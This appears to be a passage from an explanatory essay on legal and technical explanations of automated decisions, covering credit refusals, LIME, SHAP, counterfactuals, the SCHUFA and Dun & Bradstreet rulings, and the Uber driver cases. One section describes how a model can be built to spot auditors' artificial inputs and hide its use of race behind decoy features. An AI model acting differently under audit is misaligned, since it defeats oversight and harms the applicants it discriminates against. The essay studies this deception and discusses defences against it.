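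Suppose the cut-off is 640 and the people who only just pass all have late payments but little debt. Compared with them, the woman lost 120 points because of her debt and none because of her late payments, so her notice would list only debt. If the lender instead compares her with all its applicants, and they resemble the group of ten above, the notice would list late payments first. If the late payments are a mistake in her credit report, correcting it would raise her score to 660, enough to pass. But a notice that lists only debt gives her no reason to check for the mistake, so she could lose the loan.

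The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to give lenders guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms prevented them from identifying the specific reasons for a refusal. The bureau said that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms only if the reasons it ticked were specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal.

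The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said that it was cutting back its own enforcement and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The circulars had only interpreted the law, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but the bureau is now less likely to act against those that don't.

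The bureau may since have changed its position. Liput (2026), the chief executive of a risk-management company, wrote in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau had restated the duty in a new circular on 5 May 2026, but a single trade column is weak evidence for that. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

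Regulation B changed in July 2026, though its rules on refusal notices did not. The changes cover disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whatever the lender intended. The regulation used to forbid such policies unless the lender had a legitimate business reason, but it no longer does. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Unless they win, people who suspect discrimination will have to rely more on evidence of what a model actually used, which LIME and SHAP are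 meant to provide.

### A model that hid its use of race

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether a company could hide such evidence from an investigator. In their scenario, the company wants to use a discriminatory model but must first let customers and regulators query it. These investigators can't see the model's code, but they can run LIME or SHAP on it as often as they like.

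Both methods have a weakness that the company can exploit. An analyst who changes inputs separately may create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. These artificial cases tend to look different from real ones, so the company can build a model that discriminates in cases that look real but gives harmless answers in the rest. Some diesel cars similarly reduced their emissions only during official tests. The explanation then mostly describes the model's harmless answers.

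Slack and colleagues tried this with ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants, but did not test COMPAS itself. They built a model that labelled every black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. When a case looked artificial, the model instead used one or two decoys, invented features unrelated to race. They repeated the experiment with data on crime in 1,994 US communities and on 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often switching to decoys kept the true reason from ranking first in the explanation.

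| Data, and what the model really used | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants: race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| US communities: race | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German loan applicants: sex | 91% | 85% | not tested |

Before the researchers added the disguise, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for one COMPAS defendant and gave every other feature zero. Afterwards, it gave race zero and the decoy 0.42. In the German data, the decoy was loan payments relative to income, a real item in the loan file. A lender could give that as the reason in a refusal notice without anyone suspecting that the applicant's sex had decided the outcome.

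SHAP did better against two decoys because its shares have to add up to the full difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference group. When no single feature accounts for the harmless answers, SHAP spreads the credit over several features, and race came first in about a third of the COMPAS cases. The model built to fool SHAP was also less exact than the one built to fool LIME. On real COMPAS defendants held back for testing, it gave the racist answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the LIME version.

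Slack and colleagues changed how quickly LIME's weights fell with distance and how many typical cases SHAP used for comparison, but the deception worked as well as before. Switching methods was more effective at exposing it, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The deception also failed when the model could not reliably distinguish artificial cases from real ones.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reviewed the research on common explanation methods and rated each from 1 to 5. LIME got 1 for resistance to manipulation and SHAP got 4. The ratings are only meant to compare the methods with one another, but 4 still seems high for SHAP, which identified the wrong main reason for at least two thirds of the COMPAS defendants.

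The experiment also weakens the case for rerunning a model with changed inputs. The New York prisoner's new COMPAS score came from a real person's record. LIME and SHAP also run the real model, but on invented records, and a dishonest owner can build the model to treat those records differently from real ones.

### When the methods disagree

Honest lenders can get conflicting explanations as well. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about cases in which two methods explained the same output differently, and 84 per cent said they met this problem in their daily work. The researchers called for measures that would help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Without such measures, a lender has little basis for choosing between a LIME explanation that attributes a refusal to late payments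 and a SHAP explanation that attributes it to debt.

One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train the model so that they agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust during training, and recommends using explanations alongside other ways of checking a model. Training for agreement is convenient for developers but less clearly good for a refused applicant, because two methods can agree on the wrong reason, and conflicting explanations are one of the few signs that an explanation is unreliable.

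### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a lender can mislead people without rigging its model. They focus on situations where the party supplying the explanation wants its decision to stand. A lender facing a complaint has a reason to choose a flattering explanation, unlike a developer looking for bugs.

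They argue that an explanation in terms of a model's inputs can include only what the model represents. A credit model might record that a payment was late but have no input for the bank's computer failure that delayed it. The explanation would then leave out the failure, which is the fact the applicant would most want to argue about.

Bordt and colleagues say that even if people accept the inputs as they are, there is no single true explanation to check the lender's against. In the invented example, all three comparisons describe the same model correctly. The lender wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. It can calculate the woman's shares against several reference groups and send her the result least likely to cause trouble. It can choose among counterfactual explanations in the same way. An examiner who repeated the calculation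 would find no mistake.

The strength of this argument depends largely on who chooses the comparison, although the argument seems to follow from the ambiguity of the methods. If the woman's expert could run SHAP on the model, the expert might choose a different comparison, and a judge could hear both sides defend their choices. The judge would still have no single true explanation, but the lender would no longer have the advantage of being the only one to choose.

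### How much an honest explanation reveals

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* considers a lender that isn't trying to deceive anyone and calculates everything exactly. The paper's theorems are about whether an explanation lets the recipient learn anything about a model's behaviour that they couldn't learn from the decision alone.

If the woman could list every model of the lender's general type that would give her a score of 520, she could use her SHAP values to cross out every model that would have produced different values. The explanation is informative if some pattern of scores for a random sample of other applicants was possible under the full list but isn't under the shorter one. If the shorter list still allows every pattern the full list did, she has learned nothing about how the model would treat anyone else, including someone almost exactly like her.

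SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of possible applicants who match her exactly on at least one input, such as income to the penny. A deep enough tree can give those possible applicants whatever scores produce her SHAP values, while giving the people in the sample any scores. Collecting any number of other applicants' explanations doesn't solve the problem.

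If the number of questions is limited and the woman knows the limit, SHAP becomes informative, because a tree with a limited number of endings cannot fit every possible pattern. But the limit may be too high to help. The tree lender's 500 trees of eight questions can be joined into a single tree of up to 4,000 questions, which could have 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ endings. The proof requires a sample larger than the number of endings, and no lender will ever have that many applicants.

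The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, so that two people almost never match exactly. Credit files contain many yes-or-no entries and small counts on which people do match, and with such data SHAP values can reveal something about the model. From shares of −100 and −80, measured from 700, the woman can work out that late payments alone would score 20 points less than high debt alone, but she can't work out either score. A model that gave 530 for late payments alone and 550 for high debt alone would produce the same shares as one that gave 640 and 660. With a cut-off of 640, solving either problem would get her the loan under the second model but not under the first.

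Counterfactual explanations are better if they identify the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The woman then knows that no smaller change would have reversed it, whatever the depth of the tree. In practice, the programs that produce these explanations look for a small change but do not guarantee that it is the smallest.

### Defences

Regulators could fix the reference group for SHAP, and the number of altered copies and the weighting for LIME, before any applicant complains. LIME also needs a rule for its random choices. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to these choices, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that sampling creates uncertainty that users should not overlook. With fixed settings, a lender could no longer try several comparisons and pick the most convenient. The choice of reference group would still be debatable, but it would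 be a public decision that applied to everyone. Fixed settings would not stop a lender that had rigged its model, and the lender might even learn from them which tests to prepare for.

Outside access lets people other than the lender choose the method and the comparison. Slack and colleagues' experiment shows that an examiner who sees only the model's outputs can be fooled if they rely on one method and the lender knows which. An examiner who didn't announce the method, or used several, would be harder to fool. One who could also read the code might find the part that separates real cases from artificial ones.

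Checks on real data are the hardest to evade, because a lender that wants to discriminate against real applicants cannot disguise what its model does to them. Past decisions are the best data to check, since the lender made them before it knew which ones an examiner would pick. The examiner can test whether an explanation predicts those decisions. In the COMPAS experiment, this test would have exposed LIME's explanations as false, because they pointed to a decoy feature that had no connection with the labels real defendants received. Counting the labels by race would also have revealed the discrimination, because the model labelled every black defendant high risk and nobody else.

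Real discrimination is rarely so complete. A lender might use race only in borderline cases, and a count would then show a modest gap that differences in income might also explain. The examiner could take real borderline applications, change only the race and run them again. These copies should look much more like real applications than LIME's do, although Slack and colleagues did not test whether a rigged model could still detect them.

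## Dun and Bradstreet and SCHUFA: explaining a credit refusal

An examiner can rerun a lender's model, but a customer who is refused credit usually has to ask the company what happened. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them. Credit bureaus score people's creditworthiness and sell the scores to other businesses, and people in Austria and Germany have gone to court to find out how much the GDPR obliges these bureaus to tell them.

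### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator said her credit standing was too low, relying on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect a mistake, and she complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

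CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to enforce this decision, was unsure what to make the company disclose. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. The CJEU answered three years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

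The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment of 27 February 2025. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The CJEU suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. It also ruled that handing over the algorithm is not enough. According to Data Protection Hub's case summaries, neither is a full description of every step. The tree lender's 4,000-line printout would therefore fail. Steve's surrogate table might also fail, because it describes a calculation that the lender never applied.

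National courts had often required less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reviews rulings in which they accepted general information, such as the categories of data and the main factors, and held that people need not be able to recalculate their scores. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court required only the weights that a company used across all its cases. CK could have learned from such weights that income usually counts for a lot, but not what had gone wrong with her assessment.

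Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. They must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a general rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. Eric Loomis would have been better off under the European procedure, because a judge in Vienna can insist on seeing what Dun & Bradstreet wants to keep secret, whereas the Wisconsin justices asked how COMPAS worked and got few answers. CK may still have to trust the judge's interpretation of the information, and many judges would need expert help to understand it.

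The CJEU does not decide disputes itself, so CK's case went back to Vienna.

### SCHUFA's four appeals

A credit bureau can also argue that it only supplies a score and the bank makes the decision. The CJEU addressed this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. Górski explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This helps people who want an explanation from the bureau, but they have to prove that the bank relied strongly on the score, and the evidence is in the bank's files.

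Four people had this difficulty after SCHUFA wrote to them in 2023. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters. Each listed the data SCHUFA held and the scores it had sent to businesses in the previous twelve months. Each score came with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and the length of the person's credit history. The letters also gave a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

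*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man whose base score was 20.22 per cent. His scores also included estimates of how likely he was to meet his obligations, which ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent for enquiries from a single bank. SCHUFA calculates different values for different purposes, which may account for some of the gap, but it did not explain the gap in its letter. He sued to make SCHUFA explain how it had calculated his scores. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed that part of his claim, but the higher regional court in Dresden then partly upheld it.

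On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside the parts of the Dresden rulings that went against SCHUFA in all four cases, and ordered new hearings. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) notes that SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now. The headline of *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) called it a decision in favour of the data collectors. That describes the result fairly, but the court's written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA.

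According to Rijo, the judges held that SCHUFA must explain any score that was decisive when a business turned someone down. It has to tell the person what rating it gave each type of data and how much each rating counted relative to the others. It cannot withhold this information merely by claiming that its method is a business secret. The judges also made it easier for claimants to prove their case. Pfitzer reports that a claimant can rely on the short time between SCHUFA sending a score and the refusal. The judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

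The Dresden court must now examine each score and decide which were decisive. The claimants must also reword two requests that the judges found too vague. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the ruling brings consumers more clarity but also higher hurdles. The hurdles are highest for people who want to check a score before it harms them. The judges doubted whether the GDPR right covers the base score, so the man may never learn how his 20.22 per cent was calculated.

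SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model. Hubrig (2026) warns readers not to dismiss the judgments as outdated for that reason, because they set a dangerous course for the future, in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly, "transparency only once it hurts"). The replacement could also make past scores harder to explain. To account for scores it sent out in 2022 and 2023, SCHUFA needs the old model and the data as they stood at the time, and the Dresden court will be asking for them at least three years later.

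### Newer rights to an explanation

Two newer EU laws also entitle people to an explanation, but they differ from the GDPR in what a person has to show and who has to provide the explanation.

| Law | When it applies | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | An automated decision, including a score on which another company draws strongly | The company that processed the data, such as a credit bureau | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data |
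| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check that involves automated processing | The lender | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation that used the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

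The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Member states had to write it into national law a year earlier, but the German Bundestag's legal affairs committee did not report on the bill until April 2026 (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). Górski points out that the directive requires borrowers to prove much less than the GDPR does, because they need only show that the credit check involved automated processing. The claimants suing SCHUFA in Dresden must still meet the GDPR's stricter requirement.

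However, the directive puts the duty on the lender, who may not know how the bureau arrived at the score. A bank might be able to say only that it refused everyone with a score below a certain level. Górski mentions this problem, which arises whenever several companies share responsibility for a system and keep secrets from one another. The directive also applies only to credit, and an ordinary phone contract is not a loan, so someone in CK's position would still have to rely on the GDPR.

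The EU has postponed Article 86 of the AI Act to December 2027. Górski thinks it will not apply to credit scoring even then, because it applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. This seems correct for loans. But a landlord or phone company might give a score some weight without drawing strongly on it. Neither the GDPR nor the directive would then clearly apply, so Article 86 might. Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right to have a human review an automated decision, which Uber drivers have used to challenge their dismissal by software.

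None of these laws requires a particular technique. The CJEU suggested telling a customer how different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

### Finding the smallest change

The computer scientists and lawyers who study counterfactual explanations mostly build on a paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They define the explanation of a case x as the altered case x′ that solves this problem:

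min over x′, max over λ, of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the score the person needs, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real case and the altered one. The squared term, weighted by λ, penalises altered cases whose scores miss y′, and the distance term penalises large changes. A program raises λ until the altered case's score is close enough to y′.

Suppose a lender uses this formula, with a pass mark of 35:

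score = 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 5 × years at current address − 15 × missed payments

An applicant earns €2,500 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on record. She scores 25 + 10 − 15 = 20, which is 15 points short of the 35 needed. She would have passed with €1,500 more a month, with three more years at her address, or without the missed payment.

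If the program can change only her income, and each extra €1,000 counts as a distance of 1, its best answer falls 1/(20λ) points short of the pass mark of 35. When λ is 0.01, the best answer is €1,000 more income and a score of 30, because the extra distance needed to reach 35 outweighs the last five points. When λ is 1, the best answer gives a score of 34.95.

Once the program can change any of the three items, the answer depends on how it measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much people in the data typically differ on that item. This makes changes in income and changes in years comparable, but the result depends on who is in the data. The table gives the distance for each of her options under different ways of measuring it, with the shortest in bold.

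| How the lender measures distance | €1,500 more a month | Three more years at address | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers, income in thousands | 1.5 | 3 | **1** |
| Divided by typical differences of 1, 4 and 1 | 1.5 | **0.75** | 1 |
| Divided by typical differences of 3, 2 and 1 | **0.5** | 1.5 | 1 |

Each row gives a different "smallest" change, and all of them describe the formula correctly. Suppose the record of a missed payment is wrong and the applicant has always paid on time. Her true score is 35, and the lender should have accepted her. If the lender measures distance as in the last row and reports only the nearest change, it will tell her that she needed €1,500 more a month. She may spend a year looking for a better-paid job without learning that the false record decided her case. Meanwhile, other lenders will see the same record.

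The advice may not work. Huang and Grote draw on research by Karimi and colleagues, who found that counterfactual explanations often ignore how one feature affects another. If the applicant follows the lender's advice by taking a job that pays €4,000 in another town, and moves there, her years at her address drop to zero. She then scores 40 + 0 − 15 = 25 and fails again.

### Which mistakes a counterfactual reveals

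Advice about income offers the applicant recourse, a way to get credit in the future, but she needs to contest the refusal she has already received. Whether a counterfactual explanation gives her enough evidence to trigger a review depends a good deal on what went wrong.

A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. Kyle Behm had bipolar disorder, and employers' software rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after he did badly on personality tests. To build a case, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness had lowered his result but did not affect his work, as reports from his earlier jobs suggested. But if an applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, Huang and Grote would let him demand a review on that basis alone, even if a smaller change, such as another year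 of experience, would also have got him the interview.

An applicant can learn about discrimination only after someone tests for it, and changing one attribute at a time may not expose it. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. For race and sex, an investigator has to test three changes, including the change to both. The number roughly doubles with each added attribute, reaching 1,023 for ten.

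Counterfactuals are less useful when a model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him the model would have given a different prediction if he were not vegan. The pattern is real, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. He can use the explanation only if he knows enough medicine to recognize that he is an exception.

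When a refusal is based on wrong data, a counterfactual reveals the error only by luck. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show her debts as too high relative to her income. She can spot the mistake if the bank tells her the level she needed, since she is already below it, but not if it tells her about some other factor. They conclude that the bank should show people their records, let them correct the mistakes, and run the application again.

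This would have solved our applicant's problem in an afternoon. It would only partly help SCHUFA's claimants, who already had lists of their data but could not tell why one bank had received such different scores. And as Glenn Rodríguez found with COMPAS, a person who spots a mistake also needs a rerun to show that it affected the score.

### Letting people ask again

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to test their own counterfactuals on the model, a limited number of times. Behm could ask whether the decision would change if his test result were different, and then if his race were. He is better placed than the employer to choose the questions because he knows about his bipolar disorder and his job reports, and the employer doesn't. It would also be harder for an employer to rely on a single explanation that suits it. Stewart's proposed right to reruns is similar,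 but Huang and Grote pay more attention to what happens when people don't know what to ask.

Behm might not have realised that his illness was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient with a headache, who knows everything about his own habits but not which of them is causing the pain. They suggest giving people a case worker who knows the law, the field and earlier complaints about the same model, and publishing a short document that lists the features that most affect the model's output on average. Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much the right to an explanation is worth.

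The lender has to limit the number of questions because people can use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. If the lender returns a full score each time, three questions are enough to work out every weight in the formula above. The applicant learns that another thousand euros of income brings her to 30, another year at her address to 25, and a clean payment record to 35. If the lender answers only "pass" or "fail", she learns far less about the formula, but she can still learn all she needs to contest the refusal by asking one question about the missed payment. A model with hundreds of inputs would take many more questions to copy, so the risk seems greatest for simple formulas, which the lender could perhaps publish anyway.

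The proposal works best for a fully automated decision, which Huang and Grote assume for simplicity. SCHUFA could tell a claimant how his score would change if an old default were not on his record, but only the bank could tell him whether it would then have lent to him.

### Can an auditor spot a convenient explanation?

An auditor might instead check the explanations a lender has sent out. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how well this works. They assume the lender has a rule for ranking counterfactuals, such as preferring those that change the fewest items. The lender is cherry-picking if it gives someone an explanation its rule does not rank first. In their example, Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have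 got it if she had been a man. Bob says he prefers explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation, which changes only one item.

A careful lender can avoid this trap by choosing its rule for ranking counterfactuals after it has seen them. Hinns and colleagues describe a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Of the counterfactuals the lender has found, the one with the fewest changes raises her income by €3,000 and changes her sex to male. The lender doesn't want to mention sex, so it announces that it ranks explanations by overall distance, which is a standard choice. The top-ranked counterfactual now raises her income by €1,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. An auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same answer and find nothing wrong.

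Hinns and colleagues tested this on real data by training a model on Adult, a widely used set of US census records, and generating counterfactuals with a program called DiCE. The simulated provider secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. When it claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could see that some were not the closest available. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases and had to check 100 to find eight that revealed the manipulation.

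That auditor had the provider's code and settings. An auditor with less access would struggle to refute a provider who blamed chance, because DiCE picks its changes partly at random. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs that differed in whether the program could change the sensitive items. In 25 of the pairs, the run that could not change them gave explanations with fewer changes on average, so it looked better by a common measure of quality. Customers who pool what they receive, without access to the model or the method, would find it almost impossible to rule out that the provider selected the explanations.

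Proving selection is much easier than ruling it out, because one better counterfactual is enough to prove it. If Alice could query the model herself, she could ask what it would have decided if she were a man, and show a judge the answer alongside Bob's stated rule. The experiment therefore strengthens Huang and Grote's case for letting people ask their own questions, although it tested only what auditors can detect.

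The definition does not cover the applicant with the false missed payment. Each of her three options changes one item, so they tie under a fewest-changes rule, and a lender that always breaks ties in favour of income is following its own rule. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign of a bad rule, and they recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than attempts to catch cheats afterwards. One such procedure would require the lender to report every change to a single item that would have reversed the decision. The applicant would then get three sentences, one of which would tell her about the false missed payment.

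### Giving reasons instead

Górski doubts that technical explanations help consumers much, and calls them a "regulatory fiction" when companies use them alone to satisfy the law. Like Babic and colleagues, he wants companies to justify their decisions instead. In his view, a bank that relies on a credit bureau's score should not be allowed to say only that the bureau made the decision, just as a judge who relies on an expert's opinion cannot write only that the expert decided the case.

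His evidence comes partly from studies in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. In some, the lawyers received passages of text with the words that had influenced the model marked, and did not know how to interpret them. These studies are a good reason to keep such output out of letters to borrowers, but they are weaker evidence against counterfactual explanations, which are ordinary sentences. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn to reason counterfactually between the ages of five and twelve.

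A justification in Górski's sense sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argues from them to the decision. For credit, Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The lender in our example would have to state the missed payment as a fact, and the applicant could reply that it was false. The lender would also have to defend counting the years at her address, which is not obviously a financial circumstance. It could give a counterfactual explanation, that three more years at the same address would have changed the decision, without defending that rule.

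However, the lender could still write a sensible letter about the applicant's modest income, cite the directive and leave out the missed payment. Górski suggests that language models might draft such letters from the case file and the output of explanation methods. He admits that these models sometimes invent facts, and hopes to limit this with logical rules written by experts. But a letter with no invented facts could still omit the missed payment. A judge could check by rerunning the application without it. If the score rises from 20 to 35, the lender would have granted the credit but for the missed payment, and the letter should have mentioned it.

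## Uber drivers: challenging dismissal by software

Uber uses software to look for drivers who cheat, for example by taking detours to raise the fare. When Uber concludes that a driver has committed fraud, it deactivates his account, so he can no longer earn money through its app. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam wanted an explanation, as CK did from Dun & Bradstreet, but some of them also wanted their accounts back. A court ordered Uber to reinstate one group of drivers, who never got an explanation. Uber failed to give another group the explanation that a court had ordered.

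### Two rulings in 2021

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the later appeal, Uber notified the drivers that they had broken its terms by committing fraud. Nobody spoke to them or heard their side. When they asked how Uber's systems had monitored their work and decided that they were cheating, Uber "stonewalled them", according to the trade site TaxiPoint. Uber said publicly that a specialist team had manually reviewed each case before deactivating anyone, Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* reports.

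Five British drivers and one Dutch driver argued that Uber had dismissed them based on mistaken information from its own technology and had never given them proper evidence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity* (2021). Uber did not appear in court, and in February 2021 the judges ruled for the drivers by default. They held that software alone had made the decisions and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. Uber told ITV News that it had known nothing of the case and would contest the judgment (*Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's headquarters.

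Within weeks, the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a separate case. Uber defended itself this time, and the judges accepted that its staff had genuinely reviewed the decisions. The drivers appealed.

### When a decision counts as automated

Both cases depended on Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing an income easily meets that condition. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

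European guidance says that human involvement must be more than symbolic to take a decision outside Article 22. Otherwise a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click "confirm" on whatever the software proposes. Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden law professor's blog, makes the same point in slides on the first Uber judgment. In 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, proposed a stricter description, under which the reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

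Suppose Uber's software flags a driver for ten unnecessary detours. One reviewer sees only the flag and the detour count, and confirms the dismissal within a minute. Another opens the trip records, notices that eight of the trips avoid the same bridge, calls the driver and learns that the bridge was closed. Uber could truthfully say in both cases that a person had reviewed the decision, but only the second reviewer learned anything that could change it.

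### What the Court of Appeal ordered

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand. According to a note by barristers at Fountain Court Chambers, the court overturned the lower court on this point, holding that Uber had not shown the team's review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear how qualified the reviewers were. The court also found no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to dismiss him.

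Uber's claim that people had made the decisions was itself a retrospective explanation. A court could test this claim, unlike the trial judge's assurance that Eric Loomis's risk score had not changed his sentence, because a real review normally leaves behind messages, notes and some reversed decisions.

The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had gone into the decisions and how much each counted in general, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the drivers' case. The driver in the bridge example could learn from general weights that detours count heavily, but not which ten trips Uber objected to. The court also required Uber to give each driver enough information to understand why it had dismissed him, which should include the trips. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal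 rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding such information.

Six months later, two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, were back in court. Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. It also argued again that the decision had not been automated. On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber had disobeyed the order and owed €584,000 in penalties, which was 146 days at €4,000 a day, with no upper limit. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model.

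### The €824,990,000 fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of French Uber drivers. The case went to the AP, the Dutch authority, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds for the fine: Uber let software alone make decisions about drivers, and it did not tell them enough about this. The AP says Uber has since stopped both practices.

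CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the decisions the AP meant. Software blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and either temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The list does not include permanent dismissals for fraud, which the Amsterdam appeal was about.

Uber denies that it ever automated permanent dismissals. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine is disproportionate because Uber deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year out of five and excludes temporary suspensions. The AP has not published its own total, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the practice harmed.

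PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4 per cent. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 there was no final ruling. Uber may never pay the full amount. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled in court or was being challenged by companies.

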